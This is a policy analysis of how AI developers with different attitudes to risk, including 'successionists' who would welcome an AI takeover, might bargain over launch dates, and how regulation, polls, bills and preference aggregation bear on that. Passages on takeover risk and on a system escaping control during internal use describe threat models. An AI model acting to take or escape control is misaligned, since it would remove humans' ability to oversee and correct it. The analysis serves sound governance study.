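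The advantage of waiting depends on people becoming wiser. If they chose correctly only 70% of the time after a century, waiting would score 70, no better than acting now. Handing over control now would be better if the chance of something else destroying civilization first were above 26% and that outcome scored 0 on both views.

The table also leaves out the person-affecting objection that people alive today would die waiting for better medicine. If AI systems under human control can do the research, keeping humans in control need not delay that medicine. But systems capable of that research might also be able to take control.

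Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is worse when a step is irreversible. For a realist who regards other developers as roughly equal judges, moral disagreement is therefore a stronger reason to avoid a permanent handover than to avoid a trial that people could stop. Someone who denies moral facts can still have a reason to wait if they expect their values to change and care about what they will want later, but a successionist who is sure of their values and expects to keep them has no such reason.

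The developers most likely to act are also the least likely to see any value in waiting. In the example with equal stakes, a developer prefers to hand over control now only if it is more than 95% confident that successors have full moral worth. One that was 99% confident would go ahead while more doubtful developers waited. If that developer accepted that there are moral facts and that some of its critics were good judges of them, it could change its decision without coming to agree with them, because a drop to 90% confidence would be enough.

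## Bargaining between developers who want different things

Two developers can share all their evidence, take each other's moral views seriously, and still want to launch at different times. They may be able to make a deal without either changing its mind about what is good, as long as each prefers the deal, by its own standards, to what would happen without it.

### What each developer gets without a deal

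The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Neither party will accept less than this, so the disagreement point determines which deals are possible.

Take the cautious and tolerant developers from the earlier examples, with stakes of 99 to one and four to one. Both value an immediate success at 1 and never launching at 0. Suppose there are only three possible launch dates, and each year of delay costs 3% of the original benefit. Success is then worth 0.94 after two years and 0.70 after ten. If the risk of catastrophe after two years is 5%, launching then is worth this much to the tolerant developer:

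0.95 × 0.94 − 0.05 × 4 ≈ 0.69

| Launch date | Risk of catastrophe | Value to the tolerant developer | Value to the cautious developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0.50 | −9.0 |
| After two years | 5% | 0.69 | −4.1 |
| After ten years | 1% | 0.65 | −0.3 |

The tolerant developer's own preference is to wait two years before launching. If it can launch alone, the disagreement point is therefore a launch after two years. The tolerant developer would lose 0.04 by waiting eight more years, or 4% of the value it puts on an immediate success. The cautious developer would gain about 3.8 from the longer wait, though it would still prefer that nobody launched.

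Each developer measures value on its own scale, so subtracting 0.04 from 3.8 does not give the gain to the world. But there is clearly room for a deal even without a common scale. The tolerant developer would accept the longer wait in return for anything it values at more than 0.04. The cautious developer would prefer the longer wait even if it had to give up everything it hoped to gain from success, since that would leave it at about −1.0 instead of −4.1.

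The tolerant developer has already chosen the date it likes best, so persuasion alone won't get it to wait the extra eight years. Any later date is a concession, and the developer will want something in return.

### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict which of the acceptable deals two rational bargainers would choose. If u₁ and u₂ are the values of a deal to the two parties, and d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point, they choose the deal that maximises

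(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Nash derived this formula from four conditions. No other deal can be better for both parties than the chosen one. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing a deal they would not have chosen must not change the outcome. The outcome also must not depend on the units in which either party measures value. If the cautious developer multiplied all its numbers by 1,000, the product for every possible deal would grow a thousandfold, so the same deal would still have the highest product.

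Suppose the two developers can trade money for time. An extra $1 billion is worth 0.01 to the tolerant developer and 0.04 to the cautious one, which is poorer. The tolerant developer needs at least $4 billion to wait the extra eight years, and the cautious one would pay up to $94 billion. The product of their gains is largest at $49 billion, halfway between those two amounts.

That is a high price for a concession that costs the tolerant developer the equivalent of $4 billion. If the cautious developer thought a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the price it is predicted to pay would roughly double, to $99 billion. Nash's formula describes what equally skilful and patient bargainers might agree on, but people who think nobody has a right to impose the risk may still find the price outrageous.

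With a different disagreement point, the developers can reach a deal without any payment. Suppose commercial pressure would push the tolerant developer into launching now unless the cautious one also agreed to stay out of the market. Without a deal, the tolerant developer would get 0.50 and the cautious one −9.0, so both would gain from either delay. The product of their gains is about 0.95 for a two-year wait (0.193 × 4.943) and 1.33 for a ten-year wait (0.153 × 8.703), so Nash's formula selects the ten-year wait with no payment. Developers in a race they all dislike have much more to gain from a simple promise to hold back than a developer that is content with its own launch date.

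### What a cautious developer could offer

Few cautious developers will have $49 billion to spare, but the tolerant developer may want something other than cash. If it is in a hurry to save lives, it might prefer early access to new medicines or computing power for medical research. The cautious developer could also offer a share of the revenue from a later, safer launch, which would cost it nothing until the launch succeeded.

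Safety research could remove the need for a payment by shortening the delay. If the cautious developer's researchers could bring the risk down to 1% in eight and a half years instead of ten, the tolerant developer would get 0.698 from waiting and 0.693 from launching after two years. It would then wait without any payment, and the cautious developer would also be slightly better off than with a ten-year wait.

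The philosopher Toby Ord coined the term "moral trade" for exchanges that people can make because their moral views differ. In one example from *Moral Trade* (2015), a person who cares most about animals gives money to fight poverty, and in return a person who cares most about poverty stops eating meat. Each gives up something they consider less important for something they consider more important, so both think the trade makes the world better.

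The cautious developer would have to offer a successionist more in a moral trade. If the probabilities in the table are for an AI takeover, and the successionist counts 60% of takeovers as successes, the three launch dates are worth 0.80, 0.84 and 0.68 to it. Waiting the extra eight years would therefore lose it 0.16, or 16% of the value it puts on an immediate success. In return for the delay, the cautious developer could pay for research into which AI systems are conscious, promise to store retired models instead of deleting them, or avoid training methods that seem likely to cause suffering. It might favour some of these policies anyway. It would refuse to promise never to shut a system down, because that would bring back the danger the trade was meant to reduce.

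Such commitments would appeal only to successionists who care how AI systems fare. Those who mainly want the most intelligent minds to take over as soon as possible would probably still prefer the early launch.

Ord points out that moral trade requires people to trust both that their partners will do what they promised and that the partners would not have done it anyway. The tolerant developer could exploit the second kind of trust by claiming that it was about to launch and demanding compensation for the two years it already planned to wait.

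### Promises that nobody can check or enforce

War destroys lives and property, so there should almost always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave three possible reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one: they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they can't trust each other to keep the agreement, or they are fighting over something they can't divide. All three could prevent deals between AI developers.

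If the cautious developer pays in advance, the tolerant one can take the $49 billion and launch after two years anyway. If payment is due at the end, the cautious developer can refuse to pay once it has had its ten years of safety. A neutral party could hold the money until the tenth year, and on these numbers anything above $4 billion would make waiting worthwhile for the tolerant developer. But this arrangement might not restrain a developer that expected its launch to make it richer than any country, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect damages.

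The tolerant developer has its own reason for distrust, because a temporary pause could become permanent. Even after ten years, the cautious developer would prefer no launch to a launch with a 1% risk, so it would have a motive to ask for more time.

Countries often keep agreements that no court can enforce, because breaking them would end the cooperation. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2023) models this with two groups of countries, where one group wants the planet two degrees colder and the other wants it one degree warmer. Without an agreement, they work against each other and use 3 units of geoengineering to cool the planet by a third of a degree. Together they could reach the same temperature with a third of a unit. If either side cheats, both go back to working against each other forever.

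By Lehmann's formulas, this threat is enough if each side gives the next period's losses at least 20% as much weight as the current period's. If both consider geoengineering three times as risky, the figure rises to 27%, because they would use less of it in a conflict and a return to conflict would be a milder punishment. The distance between their preferred temperatures doesn't affect how stable the best agreement is.

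That encouraging result for developers with very different values holds only if both sides see the technology as equally risky. The threat of ending cooperation also works only if there is a next period, so it would not deter a developer from breaking a deal by launching a system powerful enough to settle the future. A deal about many smaller steps, such as how long to test each new model before using it, would give the partners more chances to notice cheating and respond. Lehmann adds that undetectable violations would radically change the incentives to keep an agreement.

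### Hidden thresholds

In the $49 billion deal, each developer knew what the delay was worth to the other. In practice, the tolerant developer could pretend that waiting would cost it $40 billion, and the cautious one could pretend to be less worried than it was. Safety tests couldn't expose either pretence, because they measure how a system behaves, not how much its developer wants to avoid a catastrophe.

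In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that such secrets can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 billion, and each side knows only its own figure. A deal would benefit both sides half the time. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can secure all of these deals if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. Under the best possible procedure, the two sides trade only when the buyer's figure is at least $25 billion above the seller's, so they miss 44% of the worthwhile deals.

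But the missed deals are those with the least to gain, so the two sides lose only 16% of the total possible benefit. The gap between the cautious and tolerant developers is $90 billion, far more than the $25 billion needed for a deal. When one side fears a catastrophe that much and delay costs the other so little, secrecy is more likely to affect the price than to prevent the deal. Secrecy could prevent a deal with the successionist, because the cost of delay is higher and both sides may be less sure what the other wants.

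### Threats made to extract payment

The tolerant developer could also raise its price by convincing the cautious developer that it would launch now if they made no deal. Nash's formula would then put the price of a ten-year wait at about $101 billion instead of $49 billion. Launching now would leave the tolerant developer 0.19 worse off than waiting two years, so the cautious developer has some reason to doubt the threat. The threat would be more believable if the tolerant developer had already promised its investors an immediate launch.

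*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Philippe Jehiel, Benny Moldovanu and Ennio Stacchetti, 1996) shows that a seller can profit from a dangerous product without selling it. Suppose two rival countries would each gain $1 billion from owning a weapon and lose $10 billion if the other owned it. By threatening to supply the second country, a seller could charge the first up to $11 billion for the weapon. The seller could make $20 billion by threatening each country with a sale to the other and accepting $10 billion from each to sell to neither. Jehiel and colleagues proved that the seller earns most by taking the payments and keeping the weapon when the harm to others is much larger than the value to any buyer.

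A start-up with a dangerous model could also ask for payment in return for not publishing it. Paying would prevent one release, but it would also show other start-ups that building dangerous models is profitable. Refusing to pay extortionists is a sensible policy if the cautious developer can recognise them. That is difficult because extortionists and sincere successionists would both say they were going to launch, although only the successionists would do so without payment.

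In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which considers compromise on a much larger scale, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are fairly hopeful that groups with different moral views could trade their way to a future that each thinks is very good, but they warn that threats could destroy much of the benefit. For example, a group that cares intensely about preventing suffering would be vulnerable to threats to create it. Moral conviction can therefore be a weakness in bargaining, so people might hide what they care about most, which would make honest trades harder to find.

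### Outsiders and goals that allow no compromise

A deal lasts only as long as nobody outside it can launch. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that the leading American companies usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is right, a ten-year agreement among the American companies might protect the world for about a year. The members could buy off each newcomer, but they would have to offer more each time. They could also agree that the deal would lapse if an outsider came close, which would protect their own positions but let the outsider decide when the waiting ended.

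Some goals also leave little room for a deal. Developers can easily bargain over a launch date because they can choose one between their preferred dates. They can't compromise this way on permanent human control, because humans either keep the final say or give it up. The developers could flip a coin, but few people would accept deciding humanity's future that way, and the loser would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

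Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because leaders can usually offer something else in compensation. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think compromise is easiest when groups want different resources, or want different things from the same resources. A humanist might be content if humans kept the solar system, while a successionist might care mostly about the billions of galaxies beyond it. But the humanist would have to trust far more powerful minds to respect that boundary for as long as humans existed. Someone who thinks creating such minds is wrong in itself would reject the bargain even if the boundary were secure.

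### Offers to slow down

In public, AI companies have mostly offered to match one another's caution, and they have not offered to pay for it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project that was close to building artificial general intelligence and to help it instead, provided the project was "value-aligned" and safety-conscious. The promise did not cover a rival with different values. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made some of the company's safety requirements conditional too. OpenAI could relax them if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

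Such conditions are common because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 joint statement by employees calling for international pacing. Sam Altman later told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other labs, the Free Press Journal reported in *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

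*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, which was to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would need the cooperation of other companies in democratic countries. The third would need an agreement with authoritarian governments.

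Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". These quick responses are consistent with competition pushing developers to move faster than any of them would like. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Such an offer can succeed without payment, but only among developers who would rather all slow down than all race, because it gives a developer who welcomes the early launch no new reason to wait.

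Starting with evaluators also makes sense because Amodei sees them as the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than losing months of progress, so the speed of OpenAI's reply is weak evidence that the companies would agree to such a delay.

### Competition law

Courts treat agreements between competitors with suspicion, even when safety is the stated reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that price competition between engineers would endanger the public. In 2013 it held that a drug company can violate competition law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper version of its drug. The cautious developer's $49 billion payment to its rival would look very similar to the drug company's payment.

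Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold certain safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that within a week, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the company leaders' public replies to Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. The case shows that a conditional offer such as "we will slow down if you do", which may be the most useful thing a developer can say to its rivals, can also be taken as an invitation to form a cartel.

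Officials were unsympathetic too. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

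Outsiders can reasonably suspect that a safety agreement among leading companies is a cartel, since either would slow progress and they can't see the companies' motives. They could learn more from the agreement's terms. Limits on the riskiest kinds of training, with outside evaluators checking compliance, would be easier to defend than a general promise to release fewer products.

Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance from the authorities would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves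 more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Constantin notes that companies in Europe can't ask for an individual exemption, because the EU abolished them in 2004.

### Anthropic's delay

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord did not commit them to slowing down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "police yourselves", press ahead and project optimism.

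Two months later, Anthropic went further on its own. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and related projects. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, so they did not depend on what rivals did.

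The delay probably has little effect on the whole field. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is to make the model better aligned and better protected. Such a model could reduce the risk even if it arrived on the same day.

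Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if developers kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. A repeated wait also suits a conditional agreement better than a single delay, because the companies can check with each new model whether the others are keeping their word.

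Lifland and Amodei disagree about how large the first offer should be. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, it would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

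Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two differ in their forecasts, since Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. They may also differ in how they weigh a Chinese victory against a loss of human control. Someone who mainly fears that China would use the time to catch up would see an opening pause as a much bigger sacrifice than someone who thinks neither country could yet control the AI it was racing to build.

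## Regulation when developers and the public hold different values

A bargain needs the consent of every developer able to launch, and a developer content with its own launch date can refuse or demand a lot in return. A law can bind developers without their consent. Drivers who value their time differently obey the same speed limit because the police can stop them. Similarly, a successionist and a humanist could obey the same limit on risk without agreeing on anything else.

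Any legal limit on risk has to come from somebody's values. A law against any launch with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe would apply a cautious developer's threshold to everyone, and a developer who tolerates more risk could fairly ask why that threshold should apply to them.

### Who has a claim to be counted

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, but a catastrophe would harm about eight billion people. The founder in an earlier example expected to receive a tenth of the world's gain and bear a thousandth of its loss, so the founder's threshold was about 50% when the world's was 1%. If only those able to build the systems have a say, almost all of the loss is left out of the decision.

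In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher explained that driving is usually acceptable because drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks. Someone who imposes a much larger risk than they face in return owes compensation to the people they harm. A developer might compare a dangerous AI launch to driving, which also imposes risks on strangers without their permission, but the public poses no similar danger to the developer. Compensation would be impossible after extinction, so the people at risk need a say beforehand.

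People can have a say in regulation without each having a veto. Somebody would object to any launch or delay. Seriously ill people who hope for faster cures also have a claim to be counted, as do people outside the country that makes the rules. If that country is the United States, it has only about 4% of the world's population.

### What Americans want

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was going too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation,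 and slightly fewer about competing with China.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, gives similar results. Of the adults it surveyed, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

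Like the surveys of AI researchers, these polls mix estimates with values. The most useful question is one of Quinnipiac's that mentions a downside of regulation. In response, 86% said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. But the question didn't say how long the delay would be, and some people might answer differently if it meant waiting ten more years for a cancer drug. The polls show that most Americans want more caution, but they don't provide a value for p*.

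Some of the concern may also follow party politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The figures are now 61% and 44%. Both groups saw the same technical progress, and deep values rarely change so quickly. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI development may explain part of the gap.

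Americans don't want AI companies to decide alone how AI develops, but they have little confidence in the alternatives. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), adults ranked technology companies fourth among the bodies that should determine how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its results deserve some caution. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

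### What each kind of rule acts on

Rules can change what developers believe, what they gain or lose by launching, or what they can do. Which of these will work depends on how developers' values differ.

| Type of rule | Developer that underestimates the risk | Developer moved by profit | Successionist that accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and shared testing | Stops if the evidence convinces it | Stops only if customers or investors react | Continues |
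| Liability and levies | May continue, because it expects to pay little | Stops if the cost is high enough | Continues while it can raise the money |
| Licences, vetoes and limits | Stops | Stops | Stops if the government can enforce the rule |

Disclosure and shared testing correct errors in risk estimates, so they can stop a developer that has underestimated the risk but not a successionist that accepts it. Disclosure could still affect the successionist indirectly, because employees might resign and legislators might act once they learned about the risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes existing laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

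Liability changes what a developer stands to lose. The founder who expects a tenth of the world's gain would have the right threshold, 1%, if the founder also bore a tenth of the world's loss. If success would be worth $10 trillion to the world, the founder's share would be $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would have to cost the founder $99 trillion, nearly a year's output of the world economy. No company could pay that much. If the company could pay at most $2 trillion in damages, the founder's threshold would be about 25%.

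Nobody can sue after extinction, so a developer would never pay damages for causing it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. This would make developers pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe happens. The government could also charge a levy before each launch in proportion to the risk, but it would then have to estimate the risk. Liability leaves that estimate to the developer, so it works less well when the developer is too optimistic. A developer that puts the risk at 1% expects to pay a tenth as much as one that puts it at 10%.

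A successionist developer may think a levy is worth paying. If it believes AI successors would fill the galaxy with valuable lives, little else it could buy would matter as much. But few developers can fund a frontier model with their own money. Investors who care about profit might refuse to fund a launch that exposed them to large damages, so liability could restrain a successionist through its backers.

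Licences, vetoes and limits work differently, because they remove the legal option to launch. The developer's reasons for wanting to launch then don't matter unless it is prepared to break the law. If it is, its values matter again, because it can weigh the fine against what it hopes to achieve. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, a developer that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A year of maximum fines for one violation would total $3.65 billion, which a company expecting to earn a trillion dollars could afford. The same version made wilful violations a crime, which would probably deter most executives. To stop someone willing to go to prison for the sake of AI successors, the government would need the power to shut down the data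 centre.

### Bills in Congress and the Manchester Compact

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

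| Proposal | Testing | Main power to bind developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Revised since July, with no Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
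| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, power to block release, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act relies most on correcting developers' estimates of risk. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the core of the July version as a system of licensed outside organizations that assess developers' practices. The government would intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. This design suits developers that want to be safe but may be wrong about their own systems. It would do less about a developer that knowingly accepted a 10% risk of catastrophe, unless the government considered that risk imminent.

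Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, so a developer would need permission regardless of its motives. But approval before release may come too late to prevent the greatest danger, since a system could escape control while only the company's staff were using it. The SAFE AI Act would cover this case by having models tested before internal use as well.

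The SAFE AI Act combines all three types of rule. Besides tests and safety standards, it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), violations would carry civil penalties. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

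All three bills would set a minimum that states could exceed. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state laws, and *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argued that this made an otherwise good framework harmful on balance. Whether federal law overrides state law also affects whose values count. If states can add stricter rules and developers don't want to build a separate model for each state, the most cautious large state may set the rule for the whole country, which is the reverse of the free-driver problem.

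Even with national laws, the same problem remains between countries. If the regulators in five countries each wrongly approved a bad step 16% of the time, like the lone actors in the unilateralist's curse, a developer that could move between those countries would find at least one regulator that would approve it 58% of the time. If the regulators also had different values, the developer could choose the most permissive one.

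On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would correct estimates of risk. The commitment to human control would also rule out AI takeovers that a successionist would welcome. The compact is still a proposal, and international principles may carry no penalties. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants agreement on such principles before a dedicated British AI bill.

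### Adding up different values

A licensing law needs some standard for how much risk is too much. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group should combine its members' values. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, that each member and the group as a whole judge gambles by their average value, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Under these assumptions, the value of an outcome to the group must be a weighted sum of its values to the members.

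The reason is that the third condition makes the group's value depend only on the members' values. The value of a mixture of two gambles to each member is an average of the two gambles' values to that member, and the same is true for the group. Only a weighted sum of the members' values, plus a constant, preserves these averages.

The theorem doesn't give the weights, and these can matter enormously. Take the cautious, tolerant and successionist developers from earlier. If p is the probability of a takeover, and each developer values success at 1 and not launching at 0, a launch is worth this much to them:

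- 1 − 100p to the cautious developer
- 1 − 5p to the tolerant developer
- 1 − 2p to the successionist

With equal weights, the total is 3 − 107p, so the group should launch only if the risk is below 2.8%. The cautious developer's possible loss is so large that it largely determines the total. Adjusting the scales so that a takeover is equally bad for all three would raise the group's threshold to about 30%. A majority vote on the threshold would choose the middle one, 20%. Evidence about AI can't determine which of these methods to use, so the choice is political.

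### When beliefs differ too

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities. An obvious way to extend his method to people who disagree is to average their beliefs, add up their values separately, and choose the option with the highest expected total value, but this can lead to odd results.

Suppose the tolerant developer believes the risk of takeover is 15% and the successionist believes it is 45%. Each estimate is below that developer's threshold, so both want to launch. Their average estimate is 30%. At that risk, the launch is worth −0.5 to the tolerant developer and +0.4 to the successionist, for a total of −0.1. The group would therefore refuse a launch that both members support.

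A cleverer formula would not solve this problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that no method can meet all of the following conditions unless one member's beliefs always become the group's:

1. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values.
2. If all the members give the same probability, the group adopts it.
3. The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

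A group of developers, or a country, must therefore give up one of these conditions or let one person's beliefs determine the decision. The philosopher Philippe Mongin argued that unanimous support for an action is not always worth respecting. He used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on an action for contradictory reasons.

The problem is more striking if the tolerant developer is more optimistic:

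| Developer | Risk threshold (p*) | Own estimate of takeover | Vote | Choice at the average estimate of 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 20% | 1% | Launch | Refuse |
| Successionist | 50% | 45% | Launch | Launch |

Both developers vote to launch. The tolerant one thinks a takeover is very unlikely, while the successionist thinks a takeover is almost as likely as not and accepts the risk. At least one of the estimates must be badly wrong. If the tolerant developer gave the successionist's estimate the same weight as its own, it would put the chance of a takeover at 23% and change its vote. A regulator who saw only the votes would think the launch had unanimous support.

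Averaging the estimates doesn't completely settle whether the group should launch. At 23%, the launch is worth −0.15 to the tolerant developer and +0.54 to the successionist, so the total still favours launching if the two count equally. Adding one member of the public with the cautious developer's values would bring the total to about −21.6, so who gets counted can matter more than how the developers resolve their disagreement.

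### A repair and its limits

Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a partial solution in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). They would treat unanimous support for a change as a good reason to make it only if everyone affected could hold the same beliefs and still support it.

Two men who agree to fight a duel would fail this test. Each agrees only because he thinks he will probably win, and no single estimate of the odds would make both of them want to fight, so their agreement depends on contradictory beliefs.

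The launch passes the test, however, because both developers would want to launch if they both believed the risk was 10%. The test requires only that such a shared belief be possible, so it doesn't matter that neither developer holds it or that their average estimate is 23%.

The test would reject some other launches. A more extreme successionist might think AI under human control would only entrench human rule, and so want to launch only if a takeover is at least 30% likely. The tolerant developer wants to launch only if a takeover is less than 20% likely. Both might vote to launch, but no single estimate of the takeover risk could justify both votes.

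In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (2014), the same three economists and Gabrielle Gayer suggested a stricter test, under which everyone must prefer the change whichever member's beliefs are used. The original example fails this test because the tolerant developer would refuse to launch at the successionist's risk estimate of 45%. But the test can give a single alarmist a great deal of power, since almost no launch would pass if one member of a large group put the risk at 99%.

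A regulator can avoid part of the problem by asking each developer or adviser for two numbers, an estimate of the risk and the highest risk they would accept. If everyone on an advisory panel recommends approval but their risk estimates range from 1% to 45%, the regulator should order more tests before accepting the recommendation.

People may also support slower development for different reasons. Quinnipiac found that 52% of adults worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worry more about AI agents doing so on their own. These worries are compatible, since both dangers could be real. But people agree less when they have to choose a specific rule. A limit on automated AI research might reassure someone who fears a takeover and do nothing for a truck driver who fears losing his job.

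### Regulators' own mistakes and values

Regulators make mistakes too. In the earlier group of five developers who differed only in their values, someone wanted to take the bad step 58% of the time. If developers also needed approval from a regulator that wrongly approved bad steps 16% of the time, the step would go ahead about 9% of the time. But if a rejected developer could apply three times and get a fresh review each time, at least one review would wrongly approve the step 40% of the time. Regulators should therefore keep the results of earlier reviews and ask what has changed since.

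Good evaluation methods are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation, points out that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Staffing may also be a problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes that criticism of the July bill in its title. A licence based on poor tests could do harm by making a dangerous system look safe.

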